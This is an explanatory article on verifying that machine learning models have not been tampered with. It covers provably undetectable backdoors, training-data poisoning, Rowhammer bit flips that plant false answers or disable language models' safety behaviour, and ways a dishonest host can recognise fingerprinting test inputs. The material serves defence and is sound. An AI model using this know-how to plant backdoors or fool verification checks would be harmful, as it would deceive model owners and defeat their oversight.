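An attacker can choose which numbers to change, unlike a failing chip, which corrupts whatever numbers pass through it. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that put a block into a bowl in 14 of 20 attempts. The robot succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts after 100 random changes to its control model's weights, but failed every time after 100 changes chosen to do harm.

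A test on trusted data would quickly reveal that kind of sabotage. A more careful attacker plants a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

### How much does a clean random sample prove?

Suppose a tester draws $n$ examples at random and compares the model's answers with those of a trusted copy. If the answers differ on a fraction $p$ of all such examples, the chance of seeing no difference in the sample is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

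$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 10,000 examples, that bound is 0.03%. A service that answers a million similar questions a day could still give altered answers to up to 300 of them.

The bound applies only to the kind of data the tester sampled. If a backdoor responds to a string of twelve odd characters that never appears in ordinary text, it causes no failures on ordinary text. The model would pass any number of random tests on such text, but the attacker could still trigger the backdoor by typing the string.

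The bound also holds only if the attacker gets one try. Suppose an attacker submits 100 altered models, each with a failure rate of 0.03%, and the tester draws 10,000 new examples for each one. Each model has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. The tester would need about 25,000 examples per model to bring this down to 5%.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

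*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, searching for the trigger works no better than random sampling for some backdoors. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the loan amount. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds nothing wrong.

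Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ a model with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, similar to the length of a cryptographic key, and the right side stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove separate results for testers who can only query the model (black-box access) and testers who can read all its weights (white-box access):

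| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester sees | Outputs for any inputs the tester chooses | The complete model and its training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, or in one variant about finding hidden structure in random graphs, are hard |
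| Can others copy the backdoor? | Not even after seeing it used | Yes, after seeing it used once |

The black-box result relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model contains a signature check and changes its answer when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature, so even a tester who can query both the original and the altered model can't find an input on which they differ. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check.

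In the white-box result, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces them with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then follows the training procedure honestly. Replaying the run from its recorded starting weights would therefore reproduce the model exactly, without revealing the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, so that one honest server is enough to prevent the attack.

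These results concern a customer who has no clean copy of the model. But if an attacker alters a checkpoint that its owner has already hashed, comparing hashes reveals the change, however well the attacker hides the trigger.

It is less clear how far the white-box result extends to modern models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the original proof requires a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and trained multi-layer networks don't meet these conditions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) has since applied related ideas to convolutional and transformer classifiers.

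Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks that holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. The proof requires a frozen random first layer that compresses the input, and restrictions on the later layers. Standard language models train all their layers, so the proof doesn't cover them. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in the earlier lattice-based backdoor. People without its key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work even better.

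The black-box construction can be applied to any classifier. However, when *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) implemented it for image classification, checking signatures added considerable computing time, which an alert operator might notice.

Many real attackers can only add bad examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor can't have cryptographic strength if its trigger rule enters training only through the examples' labels. If training on a set of labeled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this result.

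Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident. It offers little help in detecting a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know that one exists has no such examples.

A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a method that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. It works if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes to the input, but too much noise makes the answers worse. Further training is less reliable. They prove that an attacker can build a network that gradient descent doesn't change.

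### A few flipped bits

Some attackers alter a model while it is running by disturbing the memory chips that hold its weights. The best-known method, Rowhammer, exploits electrical interference between neighboring rows of memory cells. The damage can be obvious. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight cut the accuracy of image classifiers from 80% to less than 0.5%.

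Other flips are harder to notice. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in image classifiers by flipping a single bit. On average, the backdoors worked 99.6% of the time and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) achieved an average success rate of 98.9% on models with low-precision weights, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

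Comparing individual answers with those of a trusted copy is a better test than comparing overall accuracy. If accuracy falls by 0.06 percentage points, at least 6 in 10,000 answers must have changed, so a random sample of 10,000 images would have at most a 0.25% chance of containing no changed answer. In the stealthiest case that Li and colleagues report, accuracy fell by 0.005%, and a sample of the same size could have up to a 61% chance of containing no changed answer. Comparing exact output probabilities would be more sensitive, if the calculation is deterministic.

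Language models are vulnerable too. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, made three models give chosen false answers to two questions, about the first US president and the highest mountain. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this took four flips. The altered model still scored 81% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), but only 48% on TriviaQA (factual questions).

Guo and colleagues describe the side effects as minor, but their comparison suggests otherwise. The same three models scored 19 to 25 percentage points lower on TriviaQA after the targeted attack than after a different attack with 50 flips. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the targeted attack must have reduced the models' factual accuracy by at least that much. Comparing against a recorded TriviaQA score would have exposed the damage, but a mathematics test might have missed it.

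A plausible falsehood was also easier to plant than an absurd one. Making Qwen3-8B name a later president took one flip and left its mathematics score at 84%. Making it give an unrelated Japanese name took eight flips and left the score at 68%.

Trusted data should also include requests that the model ought to refuse. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack that disabled language models' safety behavior with fewer than 25 bit flips. A test that uses only harmless text could easily miss such an attack.

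These attacks may be less dependable than the figures suggest. *ROBBIN* (2026) notes that Rowhammer usually also flips bits the attacker didn't plan to flip, which can make the backdoor fail or visibly damage the model. Published success rates often come from one favorable result on one device, so they may not hold for other memory chips.

### Checking the bytes directly

If the owner has a trusted copy of the weights, a cryptographic hash reveals even a single flipped bit. A digital signature also helps when the attacker can replace both the file and its published hash, because the attacker would need the owner's secret key to sign the new file.

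Neither method can detect tampering that happened before the owner computed the hash. A model with a backdoor from training still gets a valid signature. Memorization tests don't rule out such tampering either, because they can miss undeclared data, as Liu and Sharma also note.

A bit flip in memory leaves the file on disk intact, so hashing the file again won't detect it. The program has to hash the weights in memory repeatedly. If it checks every ten minutes, a flip at a random time goes unnoticed for five minutes on average.

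Protecting all the weights takes some memory or time. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* estimates that adding one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would take about 0.9 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights. A single SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, but it can't show which weight changed, and the program must read all the weights to compute it. Protecting only the most vulnerable 3% to 5% of the weights takes less memory or time. This made the tested attacks harder but left the other weights unprotected.

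*BARE-AI* (2026) describes error-correcting memory as effective against random faults but not against targeted bit flips, and Guo and colleagues cite successful attacks on systems that use it. The method in *BARE-AI* instead monitors the hardware while the model runs, and it detected up to 98% of attacks on image models. Such defenses can slow the model down. In a comparison in *ObfusBFA* (2025), the existing defense BitShield made an image classifier 8.2% slower, while ObfusBFA, which obfuscates the compiled program, caused no slowdown.

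Hashing the weights also does not check other data in memory. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines bit flips in the intermediate results that a language model stores and reuses when several requests begin with the same text. Altering these results can change the model's answers even when every weight is correct.

### Inputs that react to small changes

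When a model runs on someone else's computer, its owner may not be able to hash the weights directly. Asking the host for a hash proves little, because a dishonest host can return the hash of the original file while serving a different model. The owner can still send inputs and check the answers.

He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, choose inputs whose outputs react strongly to changes in the weights. (This is a different He from the author of *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*.) Let $f(W,x)$ be the model's outputs for input $x$. A small change $\Delta w$ in the weights changes the outputs by approximately

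$$f(W+\Delta w,x)-f(W,x) \approx \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\,\Delta w.$$

The owner doesn't know what $\Delta w$ an attacker will choose, so the method makes the derivative as large as possible overall:

$$v = \arg\max_x \left\lVert\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in[p,q]^m,\quad \lVert x-v_0\rVert\le\epsilon.$$

The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the derivatives. The first constraint keeps each of the $m$ pixels within its valid range, from $p$ to $q$, and the second keeps the image close to a real one, $v_0$, so that it doesn't look suspicious.

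For the model $f = w\cdot x$, the derivative with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the most sensitive image is the brightest one allowed. This fits a result in *VerIDeep* (2018), the extended version of the paper, where the sensitive images for a one-layer face recognizer were brighter than the originals.

One input is often not enough to expose tampering. If a neuron outputs zero for an image, changing the weights that carry its signal onward doesn't affect the model's output for that image. He et al. therefore generate many candidate images and repeatedly pick the one that activates the most neurons not activated by those already picked. In one example, ten images activated 3,296 of a layer's 4,096 neurons, so a change affecting only the other 800 could still have gone unnoticed.

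The table shows how often the method missed tampering when the owner could see only the model's top answer:

| Tampering | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recognizer | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs mistaken for any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs mistaken for a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
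| Model compressed to save storage | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

In *VerIDeep*, the method also detected more than 95% of cases in which random noise altered 1% of a small model's weights.

Detecting the speed-limit attack with a miss rate of one in 100 million took three sensitive images or 309 ordinary ones. The figure of 309 implies that the attack changed the answers to about 6% of ordinary images, making it much cruder than the recent one-bit backdoors. If an attack changed only 0.06% of answers, reaching the same miss rate would take about 31,000 ordinary images. He and colleagues' results don't show how many sensitive images would be needed to detect such an attack.

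The paper reports no false alarms and attributes this to deterministic calculation. If the host switches to another GPU or batch size, false alarms could occur because rounding might change a close decision. The test also can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate update, so the owner has to create new images after every update.

### What if the attacker knows the test?

An attacker who knows the exact images can defeat the test by storing the correct answers. They should also be able to alter the model without changing those answers. For small changes, preserving ten output values for each of ten images puts 100 conditions on the weights. A model with a million weights can still change in at least 999,900 independent directions.

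Knowing only the method helped attackers much less in He and colleagues' experiments. The simulated attackers generated their own sensitive images and fine-tuned the altered model on them to evade detection, but this moved the model further from the original and made the tampering easier to catch. With one test image, the miss rate for the first stop-sign attack fell from 12.26% to 4.82%.

A dishonest host has another option, which is to recognize the test inputs and answer only those with the original model. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, prove that sensitivity itself helps the host do this. For a given range of possible tampering, let $s(x)$ be the probability that the answer to $x$ changes, and let $\Delta$ be the average of $s$ over test inputs minus its average over ordinary inputs. The best possible detector then has an accuracy of at least

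$$\frac{1+|\Delta|}{2},$$

averaged equally over test and ordinary inputs. For the five testing methods they examined, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.06 to 0.42, which guarantees an accuracy of only 53% to 71%.

Detectors that used other differences did far better. One of the five methods chooses inputs by how strongly the outputs react to changes in the last layer's weights, much as He and colleagues do. When the host knew which method the owner was using, its detector recognized 99.8% of these inputs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary ones. He and colleagues had expected that an attacker could hardly tell their images from ordinary ones.

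Suppose tampering changes the answers to 90% of sensitive inputs but 6% of ordinary ones. If the host recognizes 99.8% of the sensitive inputs, only 0.2% reach the altered model, and the owner sees a wrong answer for 0.18% of all sensitive inputs. Ordinary inputs then reveal the tampering about 33 times as often. Hoque and colleagues found the same reversal for all five methods when the host knew the method.

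Keeping the method for generating test inputs secret can make them harder to recognize. When Hoque and colleagues tested detectors on inputs from one method after training them only on the other four, recognition fell to 54% for one method but stayed at 98% or more for three others. Making the test inputs less conspicuous also made them less sensitive or harder to generate.

### Published, secret and freshly drawn test data

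Published examples are fine for finding accidental damage, but an attacker can make sure the altered model answers those examples correctly.

Secret examples prevent this only while they remain secret. Sending them to an untrusted host reveals them, since the host can record every request. Pass-or-fail results also leak information, because an attacker who can submit many altered models learns which changes pass. A fixed secret set is therefore safer on the owner's machines, and the people who can change checkpoints shouldn't have access to it.

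The third option is to draw new examples at random after the other party has committed to a model, for instance by publishing its hash. The attacker can't adapt the model to examples that nobody has chosen yet. Su and colleagues' training audits and Zeno's screening of updates rely on the same order of events.

| Test data | What an attacker can do | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Preserve or store the exact answers | No visible accidental damage on these examples |
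| Secret and fixed | Learn the examples from earlier tests | The $3/n$ bound, if the examples were a random draw and are still secret |
| Drawn at random after the model is fixed | Use triggers that ordinary data don't contain | The $3/n$ bound for data of this kind |

A paired test is still possible with new examples, because an owner with a trusted copy can run both models on them and compare the results answer by answer. When the model runs on an untrusted host, the examples should also resemble real users' requests in length, format and timing. Otherwise the host could recognize a burst of 10,000 test questions without looking at their content.
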